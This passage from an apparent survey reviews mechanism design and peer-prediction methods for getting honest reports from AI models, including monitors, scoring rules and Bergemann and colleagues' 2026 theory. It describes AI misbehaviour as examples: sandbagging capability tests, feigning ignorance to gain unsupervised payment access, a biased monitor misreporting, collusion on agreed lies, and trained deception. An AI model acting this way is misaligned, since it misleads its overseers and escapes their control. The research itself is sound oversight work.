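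Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar like this exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, unless approval is worth too much. In the example the limit is 4, because an agent that is 80% sure loses only 100 × 0.2² = 4 by claiming to be certain. The overseer also has to know what approval is worth to the agent, just as the judge has to know G.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study decision-makers who don't know what their experts stand to gain or lose. In their example, a city asks experts how likely an extreme storm is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers, and pays them for accuracy once it has seen the weather. Some experts have ties to construction companies and gain from higher spending, others own land that the barriers would spoil, and the city can't tell which are which. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that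 no mechanism with a limited budget can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew the experts' true beliefs, unless that decision would be the same whatever they believed.

The reason is that the penalty for a small lie is tiny. Under the scoring rule above, an expert loses 1 by exaggerating by ten percentage points, but only 0.01 by exaggerating by one point. If each point of exaggeration brings the expert 0.05 through higher spending, a ten-point lie isn't worth telling but a one-point lie is, and the most profitable lie is 2.5 points. Larger payments for accuracy make the most profitable lie smaller but never reduce it to zero.

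The damage grows with the experts' stakes and falls as the city's budget rises. If the city spends in proportion to the experts' average estimate, consulting more of them also helps. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to run a disputed program, is harder to protect because a tiny change in a report can reverse it. Wüthrich and colleagues show that no budget can reduce the worst-case error in such a decision below a certain minimum. If the experts' stakes come from bribes, however, they find that a judge with enough money can make bribery too expensive for the briber.

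### Rival experts who reveal the truth

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that biased experts can reveal everything, even when the judge pays them nothing and never checks what they say. This is usually possible when a question has several dimensions and the judge consults more than one expert.

Suppose the city has to choose both the height and the length of a flood barrier. One expert always wants it a metre higher than the city would but agrees with the city about length, and another always wants it longer but agrees about height. If the city asks the first expert only about length and the second only about height, neither has a reason to lie. If each expert is biased about both, the city can ask each one about a combination of height and length on which that expert agrees with the city. For one standard type of preferences, the working-paper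 version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that this works if the experts report simultaneously and their biases point in different directions.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI models. In its example, a doctor consults several models, and each model's payoff depends on both the patient's benefit and sales of its own company's drugs. Each sale comes at a rival's expense, so the biases cancel out when the payoffs are averaged, leaving only the patient's benefit. More generally, the paper assumes only that some weighted average of the models' payoffs comes close to what the user wants.

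Suppose the doctor often prescribed the wrong drug, and any one of the models could tell her enough to choose the right one. Telling her would raise the patient's benefit, and therefore the models' average payoff. At least one model's payoff would have to rise, so its provider would prefer to have it tell her. An outcome in which she often prescribes the wrong drug therefore can't be an equilibrium. The argument assumes that each provider commits in advance to how its model will converse, and that the doctor knows these commitments and responds optimally.

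Collina and colleagues also tested whether the weighted-average assumption is realistic. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt and then under up to 100 rephrased versions. The best weighted mix of the rephrased versions matched the original more closely than any single version did. But rephrasing a prompt produces errors that scatter around a target, and averaging would not remove a bias that every model shared.

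These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they make different assumptions about what the experts want.

| | What the experts want | What the judge needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wüthrich and colleagues | Accuracy payments, plus a private stake in the decision that is the same whatever the facts are | An event that later settles the question | No mechanism can rule out manipulation |
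| Battaglini | A decision that depends on the facts, but with a bias | Several dimensions, and knowledge of each expert's bias | Telling the whole truth is one equilibrium |
| Collina and colleagues | Payoffs with a weighted average close to the user's own | Providers that commit to how their models converse | The user does about as well as with an aligned model, in every equilibrium |

Neither of the two positive results covers a pair of models rewarded only for winning an argument about whether a program is flawed. The question has one dimension, and the models disagree about it completely, so the judge can't divide it between them. No weighted average of their payoffs can match the judge's payoff either, because both depend only on who wins. Any average is therefore the same whether or not the program is flawed. Developers could change this by also rewarding each model according to how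 well the program performs, but somebody would then have to measure its performance.

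## Scoring AI models against one another's answers, 2004–2026

Solomonic mechanisms rely on claimants' preferences changing with the state, whereas peer prediction relies on their expectations changing with the evidence they see. A model that has found a flaw in a program should assign a higher probability to another model reporting one. If the judge rewards each model according to how its report relates to the others' reports, this difference in beliefs can make honesty the best strategy, even for models whose preferences are the same in every state.

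The approach only partly avoids the impossibility result for identical preferences, because it makes honesty one of several equilibria. Like Della Penna's proposal, it assumes that the reporters have no stake in the judge's decision.

### A score for predicting the next report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They were thinking of product reviews and similar ratings, where nobody can check whether a rater is honest. Their 2004 draft gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% if it is bad.

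Suppose Ann and Beth both try the product, and Ann has a bad experience. She now thinks the product is probably bad, but she still gives Beth a 54% chance of a good experience. If the judge paid them for agreeing, Ann would do best to say "good".

The judge therefore rewards Ann for helping him predict Beth's report. He calculates that Beth has a 71% chance of a good experience if Ann had one, and a 54% chance if Ann didn't. Ann's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to Beth's report after hearing Ann's. This is a proper scoring rule, like the one Lovén and Tarkoma use, except that it scores Ann's report against Beth's instead of against a later event.

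| | Beth says "good" | Beth says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says "good" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Ann says "bad" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If Beth is honest, Ann can expect after a bad experience

- 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69 from saying "bad"
- 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75 from saying "good"

So she tells the truth. The judge can add the same amount to every score to make the payments positive. He does all the calculation, but he has to know how common good products are and how often experiences mislead.

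Ann gains only about 0.06 by being honest in this example. If she were a friend of the seller and stood to gain 6 from a favourable review, the judge would have to multiply all the scores by around 100 to keep her honest. Miller and colleagues suggest this kind of scaling for conflicts of interest, but it requires the judge to know how much a rater could gain by lying, as does the bet on whether a program will fail. Bergemann, Koh and Morris address this problem in their 2026 theorem on peer scoring.

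### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method for judges who don't know these probabilities. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain, it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

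score = ln(share of people who gave the answer / average share predicted for it)

The average prediction is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of reviewers say a program is flawed, and the average prediction of that share was 30%. Each reviewer who said so scores ln(40/30) = 0.29. The other 60% say it is sound, against an average prediction of 70%, and each scores ln(60/70) = −0.15.

Weaver and Prelec use a survey about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why this favours honesty. People who exaggerate think the practice is more common than honest taxpayers think it is. They also know that honest taxpayers disagree, so they expect the group's average prediction to be too low and "yes" to be surprisingly common. Honest taxpayers can reason the same way about "no". This works even for someone who expects to be in the minority. The proof assumes a very large group whose members start with the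 same beliefs and update them correctly.

Weaver and Prelec tested the method on people who had a reason to lie. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which did not exist. In one group, the third with the highest truth serum scores won $25 each, while in the other the winning third was chosen at random. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The group paid by score claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the other group, and about as many real ones, even when they also earned money by exaggerating.

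The researchers had told this group that honesty would earn higher scores, so the effect may partly reflect trust in the researchers. But in another study they paid people by score without any explanation, and the participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is good evidence that the score can change what people report.

### When everyone gives the same answer

The scores in the table also reward a worthless strategy. If Beth always says "good", Ann gets −0.34 by saying "good" and −0.62 by saying "bad", so both always saying "good" is an equilibrium. They prefer it to honesty, which gives each of them −0.63 on average. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, but with a lower score.

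Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, proved that if a mechanism scores participants only against one another's reports, and each has a finite number of possible reports, then it has an equilibrium in which the reports are uninformative. If the participants had no private information, they would still be playing a finite game, and every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly one with random choices. When they do have private information, a participant can't gain by using her own if the others ignore theirs and play that equilibrium, so the same uninformative reports are still an equilibrium.

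Waggoner and Chen also proved that if payments depend only on the reports, and the judge assumes no limits on what the participants might know, no mechanism can guarantee an equilibrium in which everyone has a definite reason to tell the truth. Suppose only Ann can tell whether a program has a subtle flaw. Beth reports the same thing either way, so the report that pays Ann best is the same whether the program is flawed or sound. Miller and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the judge knows how the participants' information is related, and Prelec avoids it by restricting what the participants can know. The result is discouraging for AI oversight because a judge most needs a warning when only one model can give it.

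Simply paying for agreement can even lead two people to deny something they both know. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example, which works as follows for a program that may be flawed:

| Case | Probability | Program | What Ann learns | What Beth learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Sound | It is case 1 | It is case 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | Flawed | It is case 2 or 3 | It is case 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | Flawed | It is case 2 or 3 | It is case 3 |

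Ann always knows whether the program is flawed. Beth knows only in case 3, and otherwise thinks it is slightly more likely to be sound than flawed. If Beth is honest, she says "flawed" only in case 3. When the program is flawed, Ann thinks case 2 is more likely than case 3, so she expects Beth to say "sound" and says it too. Beth can work out that Ann will always say "sound", so she also says "sound" in case 3, although they both know the program is flawed.

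As remedies, Waggoner and Chen mention checking a small share of the answers or including a few trusted reporters. Both bring back some of the independent verification that peer prediction was meant to replace.

### Comparing answers to many questions

A judge who asks many similar questions can distinguish real agreement from a habit of always giving the same answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to score language models that check another model's answers.

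For each pair of checkers, the method divides the questions into two halves. In each half, it counts how often both said "correct", how often both said "incorrect", and how often they disagreed in each direction. These four counts form a two-by-two table with a determinant:

(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (first kind of disagreement × second kind)

The payment is the product of the two determinants. Suppose there are eight questions, and an honest Ann would agree with an honest Beth on all of them, with two correct and two incorrect answers in each half. Ann's payment depends on her strategy as follows:

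| Ann's strategy | First half | Second half | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Calls one incorrect answer "correct" in the first half | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Always says "correct" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says the opposite of the truth | −4 | −4 | 16 |

One lie halves the payment, and always giving the same answer earns nothing. If Beth always says "correct", Ann gets zero whatever she does, so the uninformative equilibrium still exists, but it no longer earns more than honesty. But reversing every answer earns as much as telling the truth.

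Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that no strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty, whatever the other checkers do. The proof relies on three demanding assumptions: the questions are all of a similar kind, each checker uses the same strategy on all of them, and the checkers' judgments are independent once the truth is fixed. The second assumption excludes a model that is honest about most programs and lies only to get one particular program approved. The researchers justify the third on the grounds that the models run separately, but separate models can still have learned the same mistakes.

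According to a further theorem, the checkers' behaviour settles into an honest equilibrium as they adjust to the payments, assuming they start close to honesty and stay close to it. This assumption also rules out reversed answers, which the payments alone can't do.

In the experiments, three checkers, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), adjusted their answers over ten rounds, eight questions at a time. The checkers' majority verdict was right on 70.7% of questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On a set of difficult school science questions, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.0%. The weakest checker improved from 42.4% to 69.0% on MMLU, and all three ended within one percentage point of each other.

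These gains in accuracy are large, but they provide little evidence about incentives. No checker had any reason to lie, and an algorithm adjusted the probabilities of each checker's answers to raise the checker's score. The same gains could have come from weaker models moving towards the answers of stronger ones.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) offers a reward that web publishers plausibly want, which is inclusion in an AI search engine's summary. The method scores each page the search engine might use and leaves out those with low scores. To score a page, a language model breaks a summary of the other pages into separate claims and checks which of them the page supports, so the publisher cannot choose the claims on which the page is judged. The page earns points for agreeing with other pages about the same claim, and loses points to the extent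 that answers to unrelated claims would also agree. A page that supported every claim would therefore score zero on average.

Jiang and colleagues found that this made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate. Their proof that honesty maximises a page's expected score assumes that pages are independent of one another given the truth. That assumption fails if several pages copied the same false report.

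### How well one answer predicts another

Counting agreements is difficult when the answers are long explanations. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate language model, which they call the expert, to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. The expert first estimates the probability of Beth's answer alone, and then again after reading Ann's. Ann's score is

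ln(probability of Beth's answer after reading Ann's / probability before)

If Ann's answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, she scores ln(50/20) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, she scores ln(10/20) = −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population. Both theorems show only that a single model cannot gain by deceiving while the others are honest.

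To test the peer prediction score as a training reward, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, using scores from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

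Of the language-model experiments described here, this one comes closest to a test of incentives, because the score changed a model's answers. But the model had no continuing reward for deception for the score to outweigh. The pairs of answers were also fixed in advance, so the model could not find by trial and error new answers that fooled the expert. And three of the four copies that supplied the answers were not instructed to deceive.

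Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, and measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. A model that judged the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Most surprisingly, peer prediction worked better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, even when they were over 100 times its size. The trend also held when the deceiver had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

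Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and learns little from a witness, but a weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm.

The explanation implies that peer prediction should work badly with a strong expert, and it does. In a separate comparison, the researchers measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right:

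| Size of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Judging the answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because a graded score can't closely match a right-or-wrong result. But with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A judge with a capable and trustworthy model should simply ask it. Results also varied by subject. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the right size of expert for today's much stronger models is unknown.

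Peer prediction can also reward deceivers if there are enough of them. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. The results were better with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert. Even when three of the four participants were deceiving, a participant usually scored higher by being honest than it would have by deceiving while the other answers stayed the same. This comparison shows whether a model has an incentive to be honest, whereas comparing different models' scores shows only whether the judge can identify the honest ones.

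### Truth serum on code reviews

The truth serum has done less well with language models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items and used several versions of the method to choose an answer. One version picks the answer that was more popular than the models predicted. In the earlier example, it would pick "flawed", which got 40% of the votes against a predicted 30%, although the majority said "sound".

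Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. The gap was statistically significant, and a test on 150 general knowledge and reasoning questions showed the same pattern. But the truth serum gave a better indication of how far to trust each answer, reducing the error in stated confidence by 21–32%.

Liu suggests that the truth serum failed because the models had learned from much of the same data, their stated predictions were not coherent beliefs, and they were not choosing answers strategically. Four models are also far fewer than the large group that Prelec's proof requires. The scores gave the models no reason to change their answers, so the experiment shows only that the truth serum is a slightly worse way to combine these models' answers, not whether a model rewarded by it would become more honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*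 (2026) uses the score as a reward in training meant to stop models from telling users what they want to hear.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Agreement is good evidence only if the reporters are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two models judge whether programs are sound, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second model adds no information.

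Language models are closer to the second case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

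independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.3.

The problem also occurs outside forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting gave no way to identify which one.

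Choosing models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

Shared mistakes weaken the incentive to report honestly, as well as reducing accuracy. Suppose that two models judge programs correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and both also notice whether the code is tidy. Half of the programs are tidy, and tidiness is unrelated to whether a program is sound. Under the determinant score, each model scores nearly eight times as much if both report "sound" for tidy code and "flawed" for untidy code as it does if both report their honest judgments. Once one model reports tidiness,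 the other would score zero on average by being honest. Training on the score could lead both models to judge by tidiness even without deliberate collusion.

A judge can sometimes correct for shared errors by estimating which models tend to fail together and giving less weight to their agreement. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) did this without knowing any of the right answers, and reached about 71% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 62.4% for a majority vote. But none of the methods it tested beat a majority vote on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. When most of the models believe the same falsehood, the judge may not be able to tell from their answers alone that the dissenter is right, and a score based on those answers can penalise the dissenter for reporting honestly.

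## A theory of mechanisms for AI agents with unknown aims, 2026

The peer prediction methods described so far assume that reporters care only about their scores. But a model may also care about what the judge does next, such as whether the judge approves its program or gives it more access to a company's computers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers a theory for such models. In its setting, the judge doesn't know what an AI agent wants or can do, and the agent takes its own actions after reporting.

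### What the judge does not know

An agent's *type* describes everything about it that could affect its behaviour: its preferences, the actions it can take, the information it can get, and its beliefs, including those about other agents. The agent knows its own type and the judge doesn't.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest three ways to understand an AI's preferences. On the first, literal reading, a model prefers whatever its training has reinforced. On the second, preferences are just a compact description of stable choices, so an economist can treat a model that chooses consistently enough as if it were maximising something, whatever goes on inside it. On the third, preferences are a benchmark that capable models will probably approach, because competitors could exploit a model whose choices were inconsistent. The mathematics is the same in each case, but experiments are needed to test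 whether real models respond to rewards in this way.

The theory assumes that an agent can hide a capability but not fake one. A model that can break into a server can fail a hacking test on purpose, but one that can't break in can't pass. A passing result is therefore evidence that an agent can withhold but not invent, like an input that proves a program is flawed by crashing it.

This limits what a judge can learn from tests. Suppose the judge sets a spending limit for a model. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the model always wants to spend a fixed amount more than that, called its bias. The best limit is 1 minus the bias, for biases up to a half. One model can spend at most 0.9 and has a bias of 0.1, so its limit should be 0.9. A more capable model can spend any amount and has a bias of 0.3, so its limit should be 0.7. But the more capable model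 would underperform in tests to get the higher limit, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The judge can do no better than ignore the tests and give both models the same limit, about 0.78 if they are equally likely. If the less capable model had the larger bias, the tests would work perfectly, because it could not pass as the more capable one.

Solomon could carry out his own decision, but an AI agent often does the work itself. The rules therefore have to make it obedient as well as honest. For every type, they must ensure that

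payoff from reporting truthfully and obeying ≥ payoff from any report the agent can support, followed by whatever action then suits it best

Checking honesty and obedience separately is not enough, because an agent might gain only by combining a lie with disobedience. For example, a model could pretend not to know how to use a payment system, get unsupervised access to it as a result, and then transfer money.

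### Two agents scored on each other's reports

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate their method with two agents, each of type H or L. To make this concrete, suppose a program is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, neither agent finds a flaw, and both are type H. If it is flawed, exactly one agent finds the flaw; that agent is type L and the other is type H. The judge wants both agents to run the program if it is sound and neither to run it if it is flawed. Each agent gains 1 by running the program either way, so if the judge simply asked for their types, both would say H.

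The agents' beliefs about each other differ by type. An L agent is certain that the other is H, while an H agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance of this. The judge knows these probabilities and scores each report by the formula

score = 2 × (probability the reported type gives to the other agent's report) − (sum of the squares of that type's probabilities)

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
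| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent can expect

- 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H
- 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 from reporting L

An L agent's expected score is 1 if it reports L and 7/9 if it reports H. Telling the truth raises the expected score by 2/9 for either type.

The agents also want to run the program, so the judge deducts 1 from the reward of any agent he tells to run it, which cancels its gain. He forbids every action except the one he has ordered. The agents then have only their scores to consider. If both are honest, the judge always gets what he wants.

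The general theorem covers two or more agents with any finite number of types, and any rule that asks agents only for actions they can take. The judge multiplies the scores by a number Λ. Honesty is an equilibrium if

Λ ≥ M / δ

Here δ measures how far apart the beliefs of the two most similar types are, and M is the most that an agent could gain from a lie, not counting the score. An agent can gain this way because the judge cancels the preferences of the type the agent reports, which may not be the agent's real preferences. In the example δ is 2/9, so if M were 6, a multiplier of 27 would be enough. If the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, δ would be 0.0002 and the multiplier would have to be 30,000.

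The theorem applies only if distinct types have distinct beliefs about the other agents so, like other peer prediction methods, it doesn't help if only one agent could ever find the flaw. The judge must also know what each type believes, whereas Qiu and colleagues had a language model estimate how well one answer predicts another. If the agents' preferences depend on the state, the general formula for rewards does too. A judge who never learns the state can therefore apply it directly only in cases like the example, where the agents' preferences don't depend on the state.

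### Rewards in place of fines

The other strong assumption is that the judge gives up nothing by granting rewards, and that rewards have no upper limit. This removes a difficulty with most of the earlier mechanisms, in which a claimant short of cash could not pay a large fine or credibly threaten to contest a false claim, and whoever received the fines might make a private deal with one of the parties. A reward in training is a number in a developer's program, so the developer can multiply it by 30,000 without spending more, and a model needs no money to receive a penalty.

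In 1988 the economists Crémer and McLean showed a similar result for people: a seller can use the correlation between bidders' private information to take all of their expected gain. To do this, the seller has to control exactly what each bidder expects to pay. *Elicitability* (2025) explains that Crémer and McLean avoided ordinary quadratic scores because they give little control over expected payments. A developer who doesn't mind how much reward a model ends up with can use these simpler scores.

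Even an unlimited reward can depend only on what the judge can observe. Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards achieve nothing if the judge can measure neither the agent's action nor the state. Larger rewards also do not remove unwanted equilibria.

### The other equilibrium

In the example with types H and L, suppose the first agent always reports L and the second always reports H, whatever they have found. The first gets 1, but would get only 7/9 by reporting H. The second gets 1/9, but would get −1 by reporting L. Neither can gain by changing its report, so this is also an equilibrium. The judge always hears of a flaw and never lets the agents run the program, so he is right only half the time. Multiplying the scores makes both agents more reluctant to leave this equilibrium, just as it does for the honest one.

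Solomon would have the same problem. Both women know who the mother is, so each is certain what an honest rival would say. The score is then 1 if they name the same woman and −1 if they don't. With large enough scores, this works like the harsh rule, except that disagreement leads to a lower reward instead of everyone's death, so an agreed lie is still an equilibrium.

Bergemann and colleagues describe their general results as partial implementation. They leave robust full implementation, which they expect could deter collusion between agents, to future work. A Solomonic mechanism gives somebody a reason to object when the claimants agree on a lie, whereas peer scoring penalises the agent who breaks the agreement. Agents could also reach a bad outcome without communicating. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that language models set prices above the competitive level although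 nobody told them to collude.

### Making the truth the only equilibrium

The theory relies on the *revelation principle*. Under this principle, if a mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the judge a certain outcome, he can get the same outcome by asking the agents for their types, in an equilibrium where they answer honestly. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version for agents that can hide capabilities and act after reporting. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that the principle holds in every setting only if the judge assumes that the agents will play his favourite equilibrium.

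In Whitmeyer's simplest example, each of two agents has one of two types and reports one of them. Each wants to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies, so both lying is an equilibrium. The judge can remove it by adding a third message, C. An agent's payoffs are then:

| Agent's choice | Other is honest | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | −1 | 0 |
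| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Sending the extra message, C, is always better than lying, so neither agent lies. Once lying is ruled out, honesty is better than C, so both agents tell the truth. Whitmeyer shows that no mechanism in which agents can report only their types does as well. C works like a challenge, because an agent gains from sending it only if the other agent lies. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* also uses challenges to rule out unwanted outcomes, and its claimants make no payments in equilibrium.

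Whitmeyer also shows that unlimited payments can make truth-telling the only equilibrium without an extra message. The judge starts with a mechanism in which each agent strictly prefers honesty if the others are honest, and adds side bets between pairs of agents. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be either of two types. Ann wins the bet if the two reports match, and Beth wins if they differ. If Ann reported one type more than half the time, Beth could profit by reporting the other, and Ann would then want to change her reports. With large enough stakes, both agents must report each type about as often as it occurs. The original rules then make honesty each agent's best choice. An honest agent facing honest opponents expects to break even on the bets.

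Whitmeyer's result seems to be what free rewards need, but it requires the agents' types to be independent, so that Ann can learn nothing about Beth's type from her own. Peer scoring needs correlated types, because it works only if different types expect different things of the other agent. Whitmeyer's result does not apply to Solomon's women or to two models that have found the same flaw, because their information is almost perfectly correlated. It also requires preferences over outcomes to vary with type, which rules out models that only want to win.

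### Reading two biases from one gap

One of Bergemann and colleagues' examples has a unique equilibrium. Two agents choose numbers, and each wants its number to differ from the right one by a fixed bias. The agents know the right number and their own biases. The judge knows neither, but he knows a curve that links the two biases, so that each determines the other. The curve passes through zero, and one bias falls as the other rises, so the agents always err in opposite directions.

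Take the simplest curve, on which the biases are equal and opposite, and suppose the agents are estimating the cost of a repair. The right figure is 50, and the biases are +3 and −3. Left alone, the agents would report 53 and 47. Their rewards under the mechanism then reduce to a penalty for disagreement:

penalty = (1/η − 1) × (gap between the figures)² / 2

where η is a small number that the judge chooses. If η is 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the square of the gap. The first agent's best choice is a weighted average, with a weight of 2/11 on 53 and 9/11 on the other agent's figure. The second agent does the same with 47. The only pair of figures that satisfies both conditions is 50.3 and 49.7.

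Dividing the gap of 0.6 by η gives 6, the difference between the two biases. Since the judge knows the curve, he can infer that the biases are +3 and −3. He doesn't need to correct for them separately, because the rewards already cancel most of each bias. With η at 0.01, the figures would be 50.03 and 49.97.

The equilibrium is unique because each agent still cares about the right figure. If both reported 60, the first would do better by moving to about 58.7, and the second would want to go lower still. When one agent raises its figure by 11, the other raises its own by only 9, so they can't keep each other at a wrong number. Two agents that cared only about the penalty could agree on any number. Like Solomon's test, the mechanism relies on a claimant whose preferences depend on the truth.

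The method also depends heavily on the curve relating the two biases. If the second bias were always twice the first in the opposite direction, the judge would have to penalise the second agent about twice as heavily. Suppose he wrongly assumes equal biases when they are really +3 and −6. With η at 0.1, the agents report 48.95 and 48.05. Reducing η brings the reports closer together, but around 48.5 instead of 50. If both biases are +3, both agents report 53, and the judge sees perfect agreement on a wrong answer. This is a serious weakness when the agents are language models, which often make the same mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method no longer achieves the ideal outcome when the biases can take any combination of values, and leave the best design for that case as an open problem.

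### A biased monitor and a tempting mistake

In another example, a weak model monitors a strong one. The right action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the strong model observes it. The monitor knows the strong model's bias, say 0.3, but has its own bias, say 0.1. The judge gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules, each cancelling a different bias in the strong model. If the monitor picks the schedule for 0.3, the strong model takes the right action. But the monitor has an incentive to pick the one for 0.2, which would leave the actions 0.1 too high, matching its own bias.

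To prevent this, every schedule also permits two extreme actions, here 1.8 and −0.8, with rewards set so that the strong model chooses them only if the monitor has misstated its bias. If the monitor picks the schedule for 0.2, the strong model takes action 1.8 in the 10% of cases where the right action is above 0.9. This raises the monitor's average loss (squared error from its own ideal) from 0.01 to about 0.056. Honesty is therefore the monitor's only best choice, and the judge needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

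As in Moore and Repullo's mechanism, an outcome that nobody expects to happen keeps the report honest. That outcome could still happen if the monitor wrongly believed the strong model's bias was 0.2, because it would then choose the same schedule and cause the same extreme actions. The proof assumes that the monitor knows the bias exactly.

### When the judge meets the same agents again

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the theory to agents whose reports and actions affect how the judge treats them later. Peer scoring can still make honesty an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one (partial implementation). The scores must outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying, including in later periods, and the scoring must not reveal information that changes how the agents behave afterwards.

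Tian also shows that peer scoring with a quadratic score can fail when types vary continuously, no matter how large the multiplier is. As with the experts on the city's flood barriers, a small enough lie always benefits the liar. A finite list of types avoids the problem only because it rules out very small lies.

Once a model is in use, the judge may have to rely on more limited rewards, such as permissions or future work. In one of Tian's examples, two agents compete for a single future job. Each values it at 1, or 0.9 when discounted to the present. Performing at level *a* reduces an agent's payoff by *a*²/2, and each extra 0.1 of performance raises its chance of getting the job by five percentage points. Each agent does best by performing at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to perform at that level. The judge pays nothing extra, but he can't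 multiply the reward by 30,000, because an agent's chance of getting the job can't exceed 100%. He also sees the agents' performance directly, so the example doesn't involve a disputed fact.

Future treatment can also discourage honesty. Suppose that the judge is warier of models that do better in an evaluation, so that each extra 0.1 in a model's published score cuts its chance of deployment by two percentage points. If the model places the same value on future work as before, and loses half the square of any shortfall, it would score 0.18 below its true ability. If the judge published the score only half the time, and otherwise ignored it, the shortfall would be 0.09.

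## Whether AI models reason as the mechanisms assume

Bergemann and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether real models respond to rewards as their theory assumes. The older mechanisms also assume that a claimant chooses its best reply, foresees its rival's reply, cares about the penalty and knows what its rival knows. There seems to be no published experiment in which language models play Moore and Repullo's mechanism or one designed for Solomon's problem, but researchers have tested most of these abilities separately in other games.

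### Choosing the best reply

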